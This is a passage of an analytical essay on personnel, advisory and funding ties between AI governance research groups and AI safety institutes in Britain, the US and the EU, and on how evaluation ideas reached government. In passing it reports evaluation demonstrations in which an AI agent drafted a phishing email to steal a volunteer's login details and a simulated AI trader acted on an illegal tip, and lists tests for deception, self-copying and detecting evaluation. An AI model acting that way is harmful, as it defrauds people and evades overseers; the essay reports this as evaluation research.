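Records for other institutes are thinner. GovAI names the US Department of Commerce among the employers of its 2024 fellows. That department includes the US centre, but also the Census Bureau and the office that controls exports of advanced chips, so this doesn't show that a fellow joined the centre. If one did, the move could matter more than a similar move to AISI, because the centre was much smaller. Paul Christiano's move to the US centre from the non-profit sector is better documented, and a later section covers the dispute over his appointment.

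The EU AI Office recruited from both GovAI programmes in 2024. Because that office is also a regulator, a former GovAI researcher there may have more influence over what developers must do than one at AISI, and companies have more reason to seek their favour.

Institutes have also started to arrange exchanges among themselves. Britain and Canada agreed in 2024 to create routes for secondments between their institutes. In 2025 Britain and the United States committed to "exchanging talent" between theirs, and DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced in May 2026 that a new agreement would make staff exchanges with Australia possible. None of these announcements gives the number of people who have moved. If the exchanges happen, a recruit from GovAI could bring a method to AISI, and a secondee who had never worked for a research group could then take it to Canberra.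 Haas's epistemic communities spread ideas in much the same way. A list of moves between research groups and institutes would not include the secondment.

### Why these records can't give AISI's share

The examples so far were chosen partly because they involve research groups, so they are a poor guide to how common such cases are. A slightly better check is to look at where people who have held senior posts at AISI came from.

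| Person | Main position before AISI | Known tie to an AI governance research group |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | None known |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Co-founder of GovAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | None known |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | None known |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | None known |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | None known |
| Henry de Zoete | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Senior adviser and visiting fellow |
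| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | None known |

Of the eight AISI leaders, one came directly from a research group, or two if any earlier tie counts. Most came from elsewhere under either definition. Eight people are far too few to support a percentage for the whole institute, and leaders may have very different backgrounds from the people who run the tests.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described the origins of its wider staff only in general terms. It states that its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and that its policy and operations teams include people from Downing Street, the national security community and private firms. In May 2026, the New York Times described AISI's employees as coming from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and didn't mention research groups. Moves from companies and intelligence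 agencies may well outnumber moves from GovAI and similar groups. But neither description gives proportions, and the newspaper's short list could easily have left out a smaller source of recruits.

People also leave government for companies. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had just one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was advising the technology secretary. By November 2025, Rajkumar was working on international policy at Anthropic. A study that covered only research groups would leave out moves like his, where the conflict of interest is much more obvious.

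GovAI's figures can't fill the gap because they describe what happened to people who passed through GovAI, whereas the question about independence is what share of AISI's staff had done so. GovAI hosted roughly 141 seasonal fellows from 2023 to 2025. If 2% of them now worked at AISI, that would be about three people, or 3% of a technical staff of 100. If 15% did, it would be 21 people, or about a fifth. The 60% estimate is compatible with either. The 2025 report does establish that at least one fellow and one scholar went to AISI, unless the same person had been both.

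Searching LinkedIn for staff would help, but the results would tend to overrepresent people from research groups relative to people from GCHQ. Transformer noted that Beaumont, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence, whereas GovAI wants to publicise its alumni's success because this helps it attract applicants and donors.

Public records are also biased towards undercounting moves, because press releases are mostly about directors, whereas GovAI's fellowships have mainly been for people early in their careers, who would usually join an institute at a junior level. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attempts to break models' safeguards, was 25 when The New York Times interviewed him. Few institutes announce the hiring of someone that young, although that person may have more say over a particular test than the chair does.

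Missing profiles make it hard to estimate how many institute staff once worked at research groups. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, 60 of them have public work histories, and 12 of those 60 once worked at a research group. The obvious estimate is 20%. But the true figure would be 12% if none of the other 40 had worked at one, and 52% if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but checking the same 60 profiles more carefully would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the 40 people without public work histories.

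### What a proper count would need

A proper count would start with everyone who worked at the institute on a given day, including junior staff and people on secondment. It would then need the following information and rules.

- **A list of research groups, fixed in advance.** Otherwise, whoever does the counting can raise the total by adding Constellation or lower it by removing RAND.
- **Full work histories with dates.** Leung's tie to GovAI disappears if the count looks only at her previous job.
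- **The length and type of each tie.** Three months as a fellow shouldn't count for as much as founding the organisation, and somebody whom a group still employs has a different interest from somebody who left years ago.
- **Each person's role.** Two former GovAI researchers who decide which risks to test could have more effect on an institute's independence than ten who arrange its events.
- **The same information about other employers.** A finding that 15% of staff had worked at research groups would mean one thing if 10% had worked at AI companies, and another if 60% had.
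- **Where people went after they left.** Following everyone for two or three years would show whether returns like de Zoete's are common or just well publicised.

Two people should classify the work histories separately and compare their results, because cases such as a visiting fellowship at Oxford will often be unclear. They should also publish the total under both a narrow and a broad definition, since the small table of AISI's leaders shows how much the definition can change the total.

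The organisations already hold most of this information. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni did next, which it plans to use for recruitment and careers support. It could publish how many alumni now work at each institute and how long they spent at GovAI. AISI could work out the rest from its staff's job applications. It wouldn't have to name anyone, so its totals could also include people from the intelligence agencies, who are very hard for outsiders to count.

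## Advisers, authors and funders shared by both sides

Even a complete staff count would leave out people who work with an institute but are employed elsewhere. Yarin Gal kept his associate professorship at Oxford when he became research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce, now AISI, according to the Taskforce's first progress report (2023). Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. Others advise AISI, or write official reports that its staff coordinate, without leaving their own organisations.

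### AISI's advisory board

The Taskforce named seven advisers in September 2023. Two months later it became AISI, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the same board to advise the new institute. Three of the seven worked in national security, two were AI researchers, one was a doctor and one an investor.

| Member | Main post in September 2023 | When official documents named them as members |
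|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at Montreal and head of Mila, an AI institute | September 2023, May 2024, June 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | September 2023 |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | September 2023, May 2024 |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | September 2023, May 2024 |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | September 2023 |
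| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | September 2023 |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Chair of ARIA, a government research funder | September 2023, February 2025, January 2026 |

A gap in the last column doesn't mean that the person had left the board. In AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Ian Hogarth named three members and made clear that there were others. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute named only Bengio on its website, as an example of the "national security and machine learning leaders" on the board.

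Christiano had the clearest tie to a research group. In the same announcement that gave him a seat, the Taskforce named ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, as a partner for assessing risks before the Bletchley summit. The overlap looks awkward, but the Taskforce would probably have approached the team anyway, because it had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and very few others had done such work. The Taskforce promised that its appointments would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy, but didn't say whether Christiano had any part in choosing partners. It is unclear whether he kept his British seat after he joined the US centre in 2024.

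It is hard to find out what the board does, because AISI doesn't appear to have published terms of reference, minutes or a current list of members. The Taskforce wanted the board to bring AI researchers together with security officials, and wanted Stokes-Lampard to speak about the use of AI in front-line services. The board might help choose which risks AISI tests, or it might meet once a year to hear a presentation. Its effect on AISI's independence depends heavily on which it does.

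Other British bodies are more open. The Ministry of Defence publishes the terms of reference, membership and minutes of its AI ethics panel. The Government Digital Service names the members of its Responsible AI Advisory Panel and has set aside a place for minutes. A former member of the board that advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government disbanded in 2023, told The Record that the board had kept minutes too. AISI could reasonably keep some discussions secret, such as what the head of GCHQ says about threats. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why AISI no longer lists its advisers' names, since the Ministry of Defence also has secrets and still names its panel's members.

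### Matt Clifford's seat

More is public about Clifford's interests, because he held several government appointments. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, updated in February 2025, lists his advisory seat as ongoing. It also says that a member of his family was a research scholar at GovAI and had recently been on secondment to DSIT, a tie that no list of job moves would show. DSIT also published Hogarth's interests, but it doesn't seem to have published those of outside advisers who held no other government post, such as Bengio.

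In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, which buys Anthropic's technology. Officials had approved this on condition that he stood aside from decisions that could benefit the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reports that he announced he would leave ARIA five days after starting at Anthropic. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

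Neither Onwurah's letter nor the reply from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), mentions AISI. But ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed Clifford as vice-chair of AISI's advisory board that January. If he kept the seat after joining Anthropic, the conflict would be more direct than the one at ARIA, because AISI tests Anthropic's models. He may well have given it up, since Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair in the same month. However, that may be a different post from vice-chair of the advisory board. The public should be told whether an Anthropic executive advises AISI.

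### Ben Bucknall's four affiliations

Junior researchers can have more ties than board members do. Ben Bucknall studies technical AI governance, which covers the tools needed for rules on AI to work. His profile at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes him as a doctoral student at Oxford and an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Until recently he was also a research scholar at GovAI and a technical adviser at AISI.

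The two Oxford ties are simultaneous. The profile gives no dates for the other two, so he might have advised AISI while GovAI employed him, or before or after. His role at AISI could have been one of GovAI's secondments, or a few days of paid advice unrelated to GovAI.

The dates matter because a GovAI scholar who advised AISI on whether to adopt a GovAI proposal would have been judging his employer's work.

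### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a survey of the science of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government commissioned it and chose Bengio as chair. His writers summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. A panel of representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD advises him on the content. AISI houses the secretariat, which organises the work. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025.

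Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes a team of 96 experts whom those countries and organisations had nominated. This probably confuses the panel of nominees with the full team. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel lists nominees by country, including Canada's chief science adviser, and one nominee from each country and organisation would make only 33 people. Most of the 96 must have joined another way, presumably through Bengio and the secretariat. The governments could object to a draft, but they don't seem to have picked most of the people who worked on it.

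Two of the writers, Ben Garfinkel and Sam Manning, came from GovAI, where Garfinkel is executive director. Manning also worked on the first update later in 2025. Two people among so many can't have controlled the report. Manning mostly researches AI and jobs, which has little to do with the dangerous capabilities that AISI tests.

Bengio's position matters more because he chairs the report, advises the institute that runs its secretariat, and sits on the board of the Alignment Project, through which AISI gives grants. The department expected AISI's research to inform the report, so AISI's findings can go into a document that its own adviser chairs and come out looking like an international consensus. The report has some protections against this, since the panel reviews the content and the UK government described the interim report as highlighting dissent and uncertainty as well as agreement.

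A similar dispute has arisen over a newer UN panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had emphasised catastrophic risk and given much less space to the harms of existing systems. These priorities matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members. The critics didn't doubt those members' integrity, but they objected that readers couldn't tell whether the panel had weighed and ranked the topics or had just written about what its members already studied. This objection seems right, and it applies to any expert survey whose chair doesn't publish how the topics were chosen. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, so the critics aren't complete outsiders either.

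### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting in four working groups, and companies, governments and campaigners commented on successive drafts.

Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair for the part on models that pose systemic risks. Marta Ziosi, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was a vice-chair of the group on identifying and assessing risks, which covered evaluations, according to the AI Standards Hub. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the former DSIT adviser, was one of his vice-chairs.

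These posts matter more than a seat on AISI's board, because a company that ignores AISI breaks no law. They may also help developers, who are less likely to face two incompatible sets of requirements if the people who write European rules know how AISI runs its tests.

The drawback is that agreement between the documents becomes weaker evidence. If AISI, the *International AI Safety Report* and the EU code all treat the same danger as urgent, a minister might take this as three separate judgments. But if some of the same people helped with all three, their agreement is considerably weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because those people may have brought the same biases to each.

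GovAI also advises companies. In 2025 it gave AI developers feedback on their safety frameworks, which set out what level of risk a company would consider unacceptable and how it would stay below that level. GovAI was thus helping to draft the European code, sending alumni to AISI and commenting on the policies of companies that both the EU and AISI deal with. Its knowledge of all three probably improves its advice, but it also has several relationships to protect.

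### Grants from AISI

AISI both uses and funds outside research. In October 2024 it invited universities, companies and civil society groups to apply for up to £200,000 each, and in April 2025 it announced 20 awards for work on "systemic safety", meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The larger Alignment Project was funding 60 projects by February 2026, and new partners had brought its total funding to £27m. If all of that money went to these first 60 projects, which it may not, the average would be £450,000 each.

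Single grants can reach £1m, plus computing power, according to an announcement quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). At the exchange rate used earlier, £1m would have covered about 11% of GovAI's 2025 spending, which is enough to take seriously the worry that such grants could soften criticism.

GovAI didn't name AISI among its funders for 2025. The Alignment Project's grants go to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, so they suit university laboratories better than policy groups. The grants give AISI some influence over what technical researchers study, but there is little sign that they have stopped governance groups from criticising AISI.

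### The philanthropists behind the research groups

GovAI's money comes mainly from philanthropy. For 2025 it named Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors. It spent $11.9m that year, almost twice as much as the year before. About 60% went on staff costs, which include its seasonal fellows, so donors were paying to train some people who went on to AISI. GovAI doesn't say how much each donor gave, so it's unclear whether any one of them provided most of the budget.

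Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It also gave $55m to set up CSET in 2019. Politico reported in December 2023 that it had given more than $15m that year to RAND, whose links with the US institute also caused a dispute. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institutes test.

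A shared donor can have an effect without giving orders, by supporting people who already agree with it about which risks are serious. Those people will then have more colleagues, more fellowships and more candidates for government jobs than their critics. If GovAI, CSET and RAND all recommend the same thing, an official should ask how independently they reached that view.

Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in US congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that selects and places the fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that would suit the leading AI companies.

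Horizon is separate from its funder, presents itself as non-partisan, and aims to bring technical knowledge to offices that lack it. The shortage is real, and outside organisations were paying for scientists to work in Congress long before AI was a concern. Fellows also have a boss in the host office who can ignore their advice. It still matters who pays, because an office that would never have hired a specialist in catastrophic risk may accept one for free, and no donor of similar size was offering it a specialist in, say, biased hiring software. The fellowships are good evidence that philanthropists can affect which experts a government hears from, but weaker evidence about AI safety institutes, since most of the fellows Politico described weren't testing models.

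### GovAI's board

The research groups also share people with one another. GovAI had five board members in its report for 2025:

- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge
- Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
- Helen Toner, interim executive director of CSET

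Three of the five therefore held posts at other groups that study AI and its risks. Ord was also on the board of GovAI's British subsidiary, and GovAI counted one of his papers among its own publications. McCauley and Toner were directors of OpenAI until November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. After that, people are unlikely to suspect them of favouring OpenAI.

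Boards usually oversee an organisation's finances and leadership, not its papers, so a shared board member doesn't prove that two groups coordinate their research. It does make them a little less likely to criticise each other openly. Rival schools of thought can cancel out each other's biases, as in the earlier example, but two groups are unlikely to be rivals if the director of one sits on the other's board.

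None of the five worked for AISI, as far as the public record shows. The board connects research groups to one another much more than to government.

### What a map of these ties can show

A network map linking these people by shared boards, reports and employers would be useful for showing access. The GovAI event where Leung spoke in November 2025, for example, also featured Rajkumar, Henry de Zoete and Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister. Within a year Narayan was attending cabinet as AI minister and de Zoete was running AISI. Most campaign groups can't bring four such people together, and a GovAI researcher with a proposal would know whom to contact.

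A map can also suggest a common outlook, though less reliably. People who keep working together often agree, but they may have started working together because they agreed, and some disagree. David Krueger of Cambridge helped the Taskforce plan its research in 2023 and later co-wrote the paper that criticised AI researchers for being homogeneous. Kevin Wei and Carson Ezell, who studied how companies capture AI policy, both appear on GovAI's list of publications for 2025.

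The counting method can badly distort the map. If it links every pair of people who worked on the same document or served on the same board, *n* people produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. The 96 experts on the *International AI Safety Report* would produce 4,560 links, and GovAI's five board members only 10. Most of the 96 may never have spoken to each other. One common correction gives each link a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), so that a link from a two-person paper counts as 1, a link between two of the board members as 0.25 and a link between two of the 96 experts as about 0.01. This is more sensible, but it still assumes that people in small groups influence each other more, which can't be checked from the map.

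It is even easier to read too much into indirect links. Ord sits on GovAI's board and works at the Oxford initiative where de Zoete was a senior adviser. That puts GovAI two steps from AISI's director, even if Ord and de Zoete never discussed an evaluation. The map would also leave out some conversations that mattered, because GovAI holds some of its meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

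A diagram of ties cannot show that a tie changed a decision. Tucker and colleagues made the same point about the UN panel. They found too little disclosure of members' interests but said this was not evidence of capture. Bengio might have persuaded AISI to study a risk, or AISI might have asked him to advise because it was already studying that risk. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see what AISI planned before it took his advice and what it did afterwards.

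## Tracing research ideas into government practice

If shared staff help government, some research ideas should have reached AISI sooner, or in a more usable form, because of the people who brought them. There are enough public documents to trace three ideas: testing models for dangerous capabilities, company safety frameworks, and safety cases. People who helped develop each idea later joined AISI, advised it or wrote papers with its staff. It is much harder to tell whether the government would have adopted the ideas anyway.

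### A proposal for government monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, thought that AI kept surprising governments because officials relied on occasional meetings of experts, which were too slow. They wanted governments to employ people who could test AI products and track research progress. Outsiders could do some of the work, but government would set the goals. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests.

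AISI resembles this proposal in some ways. It employs technical staff inside government, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. But Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as checking which people AI datasets leave out. They also expected governments to test what any customer could buy, and said they weren't asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. AISI tests unreleased models, which requires privileged access.

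Well-connected people saw the proposal early. Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford, later the vice-chair of AISI's advisory board, for discussions and comments on drafts. They also thanked Ghazi Ahamat, who had written about checking AI systems for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. But the government didn't announce such a body until 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called "a Sputnik moment for humanity". AISI doesn't appear to have credited the 2021 paper. The connections may have kept people discussing the idea, but they weren't enough to get it adopted before ministers were worried about AI.

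### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a more specific set of tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Some would check whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, and others, which they called alignment evaluations, would check whether it was inclined to. The researchers recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misbehaved. They said that worrying results should lead a developer to delay training or reconsider the release.

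Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked at AI companies, ten of them at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Only two worked at GovAI, Markus Anderljung and the director, Ben Garfinkel. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind was also on GovAI's advisory board at the time, so counting authors by employer understates the overlap. Whittlestone and Clark were also authors.

Three of the authors had a role at AISI or its predecessor within five months. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the advisory board in September 2023, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, joined the staff in October. That February, Leung had helped organise a workshop on dangerous-capability tests.

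AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), published its first plan for evaluations in February 2024. The table compares that plan with the nine dangerous capabilities in the 2023 paper.

| Capability in the 2023 paper | AISI's plan of February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Included, as a form of misuse |
| Acquiring weapons | Included for chemical and biological risks |
| Deceiving people | Included, under autonomous systems |
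| Persuasion and manipulation | Included, under autonomous systems |
| Planning over long periods | Included, in tests of AI agents |
| Developing other AI systems | Included, under autonomous systems |
| Spreading copies of itself | Included, under autonomous systems |
| Political strategy | Not listed |
| Knowing whether it is being tested | Not listed |

Seven of the nine appear in both. AISI also kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. Shevlane and colleagues had similarly suggested keeping some tests private so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

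But AISI's plan went beyond the paper. It included studies of whether a model helps people do harmful tasks better than existing tools such as web search, and of social effects, which Shevlane and colleagues mostly left to other kinds of research. In one AISI test, a model gave career advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. It recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent.

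Some of the similarities are weak evidence of influence, because almost anyone worried about the misuse of AI would think of cyber-attacks and biological weapons. The interest in models that copy themselves is stronger evidence, because self-copying was a less obvious thing for a government to test. Christiano's Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for this before their wider release. Its evaluation team, now METR, then worked with AISI on a demonstration for the Bletchley summit. An AI agent was told to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. It researched the student and drafted an email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

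AISI credited METR for this work. It also credited Apollo Research and Redwood Research, two other AI safety organisations, for demonstrations at the summit. In Apollo's demonstration, an AI trader in a simulated company acted on an illegal tip 70% of the time. AISI cautioned that these demonstrations were meant to inform the audience and weren't robust evaluations.

The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, named METR's team as a partner the month before Leung joined, so she can't have introduced METR to the Taskforce while working there. She could still have influenced the plan that AISI published four months after she arrived.

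The UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, provides a better-documented link. AISI took the paper's three main areas of risk as the starting point for its own plan: misuse, social effects and autonomous systems. Bengio and Christiano were among the paper's eight expert reviewers. However, the reviewers only gave comments, and also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe.

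### Safety frameworks and risk thresholds

Shevlane and colleagues also wanted developers to decide in advance how they would respond to test results. They suggested setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and telling other developers when a model crossed one. Anthropic and METR each published a more detailed approach later in 2023. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, credits these approaches with establishing criteria for unacceptable risk.

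The government took up the idea quickly. In September 2023 the technology secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and they did on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published its own list of nine possible practices.

The first was "responsible capability scaling". As the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes it, a company would take these steps:

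1. Decide what level of risk would be unacceptable, such as a significant increase in cyber-attacks.
2. Choose test results that would indicate that level of risk, defined clearly enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had reached it.
3. Commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, then reassess the risk that remains.
4. Prepare to pause development or release if the safeguards aren't ready.

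The document also recommends setting some thresholds deliberately low, so that a company has time to act before a model becomes more dangerous. Developers could follow these steps fairly easily, which makes them a good example of research becoming usable advice. But it's unclear how much credit research groups deserve, because the government thanked research institutes, academics, companies and civil society collectively, and noted that several companies were already using the approach.

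The voluntary advice became a public promise at the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024 the government published commitments from 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, define which severe risks it would consider "intolerable", and "not develop or deploy" a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies were also to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate.

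Companies kept the final say over the thresholds. They agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but did not agree to accept limits set by a government. Separately, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

GovAI worked on companies' frameworks before and after they were published, advising companies on them and designing a rubric for grading them. In November 2024 it held a conference on the frameworks with AISI. The 100 attendees came from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 papers were presented. The conference gave developers access to a lot of research, but AISI was relying on an adviser to the companies to help run a discussion of the companies' progress.

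Anderljung is the clearest personal link between this research and law. He co-wrote the 2023 paper and later became a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice. The EU didn't necessarily get the idea from him, because the Seoul summit had already made safety frameworks an international expectation.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before researchers applied them to advanced AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommended them for both companies' own decisions and regulation. They thought developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases, but that safety cases for future systems would probably require major research breakthroughs.

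GovAI and AISI then worked together on a template for a "cyber inability argument". A developer would use it to argue that its model is safe to release because the model isn't good enough at hacking to significantly increase the risk of cyber-attacks. The developer could support this with hacking test results.

The argument then depends on whether the testers found out what the model could do. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that models can have abilities nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could make it perform much better. A low score on a hacking test might likewise reflect a poor test, so anyone relying on the argument needs to know how hard the testers tried.

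Marie Davidsen Buhl was the first author of GovAI's paper. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also names her as an author of the cyber template and two 2025 AISI papers in its list of safety-case research. The cyber template's other authors included Jonas Schuett of GovAI and Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's research director. The list doesn't show who employed Buhl when she wrote each paper, but GovAI describes its safety-case work as a collaboration with AISI.

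Of the three ideas, the template is the best evidence that overlap produced something government could use, because people from both organisations wrote it together. For the other two, the evidence is that a government document resembles earlier research and some of the same people had ties to both. A template is also more useful to a testing institute than a general recommendation, because it shows which evidence a developer would need to provide.

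It also raises the clearest concern about independence. If a developer gives AISI a safety case based on this template, AISI staff will assess a form of argument that their colleagues helped to create. Outside review would help, but none of the research on alignment safety cases that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists had gone through formal peer review, probably because researchers in this area work to short deadlines. People outside the group therefore had less opportunity to find mistakes before others began using the work, although papers can be good without peer review and researchers elsewhere can criticise them after publication.

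Safety cases have had less effect on government policy than the other two ideas. AISI has published research on them, but there is little sign that any government requires one before a company releases an AI model.

### Proposals that government did not adopt

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that policymakers require external audits of highly capable AI systems and make clear that companies shouldn't release models posing extreme risks. Britain didn't give AISI the power to do either, even though three of the researchers were working for or advising it when it began. GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on a planned British AI bill in October 2024, but AISI still can't compel a developer to hand over a model.

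Whittlestone and Clark proposed publicly ranking AI products by fairness, and perhaps by environmental impact. AISI doesn't appear to have done this. Its early work on bias was closer to their proposal, but ministers later removed bias from its remit.

Groups with fewer ties to AISI also had ideas. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published just before the Seoul summit, argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for AISI to have legal powers and to work with sector regulators on testing AI in the settings where people use it. The government had named the Ada Lovelace Institute in AISI's founding document as one of the organisations whose work would inform tests of AI's social effects.

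So the proposals for legal powers failed whether or not they came from people close to AISI. Shared staff and advisers don't seem to have given research groups control over government policy, at least on a question that mattered this much to ministers and companies. Well-connected researchers may have had more influence over which risks AISI tested, since most of the capabilities on their list appeared in AISI's plan. But ministers already had national security reasons to care about hacking and biological weapons, and could have chosen those tests without advice from GovAI.

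### Whether publication would have been enough

The government could have learned about dangerous-capability tests from companies. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4's hacking abilities, and most of the 2023 paper's authors worked for developers. Officials might then have adopted much the same tests but relied more on companies, making AISI somewhat less independent.

Officials could also have read the research. *ANCHOR* cites the 2023 paper as a framework for dangerous-capability evaluations, which shows that the idea was still spreading through publication three years later. It then describes a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini models across five risk areas. Mary Phuong was the first author of that evaluation and an author of the 2023 paper, so people who worked on both may have helped spread the idea even in this case.

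Government can also buy expertise. Before the Bletchley summit, AISI hired or worked with the security company Trail of Bits on cyber-attacks and the AI company Faculty on breaking safeguards. In the United States, GovAI joined a consortium set up by the US centre and responded to three government requests for information. Consortia and requests for information are much more open than secondments, because other organisations can take part and officials can compare the responses. They are probably less useful for tasks such as getting an AI agent to work properly, which require a lot of practical knowledge that researchers may not have written down.

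The dates suggest that political demand mattered more than any one paper. In April 2023, Britain announced £100m for the taskforce that became AISI, a month before Shevlane and colleagues published their paper. The paper can't have caused that decision, though its authors might have discussed the ideas with officials earlier. Once the money was available, having people who already knew how to run the tests could have saved months.

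### Speed and technical skill

AISI grew quickly. In February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers with a combined 165 years of experience, or roughly seven years each. By May it had more than 30 researchers, had tested a leading model before release, and had made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, freely available. AISI also reported that its own AI agents ranked among the top three teams on a public test of AI assistants.

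Hogarth called the institute a "startup inside the government" and argued that governments could keep up with AI only if they released work quickly and improved it later. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI recalled that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. People who had already designed tests at METR or an AI company would therefore have been especially useful. But these are AISI's accounts of its own success, and they don't show how much recruits from research groups contributed compared with recruits from companies or universities.

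### Japan, Singapore and the United States

Institutes with fewer ties to these research groups could show whether the ties were necessary. Japan's institute works on evaluations and standards. Singapore designated an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute. Neither institute has well-known links to GovAI or METR comparable to AISI's, although English-language sources could easily miss such links.

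Japan's decision to focus on evaluations suggests that a government can adopt the idea without hiring the people who developed it. But Araujo and colleagues found that the British process leading up to the Bletchley summit had heavily influenced both the Japanese and American institutes. Shared staff and advisers could have helped establish the idea in Britain, and diplomats could then have taken it to Tokyo. Singapore is even harder to use as a comparison, because Araujo and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether its institute had come to work in a similar way.

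The US centre did have a prominent recruit from this network, Christiano. By October 2024 it had published plans and guidance, while AISI had already published test results and released its own testing software. One well-connected expert evidently couldn't make up for a much smaller team. AISI's faster start may owe at least as much to its budget and freedom to hire as to whom its staff already knew.

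## Disputed appointments in Britain and the United States

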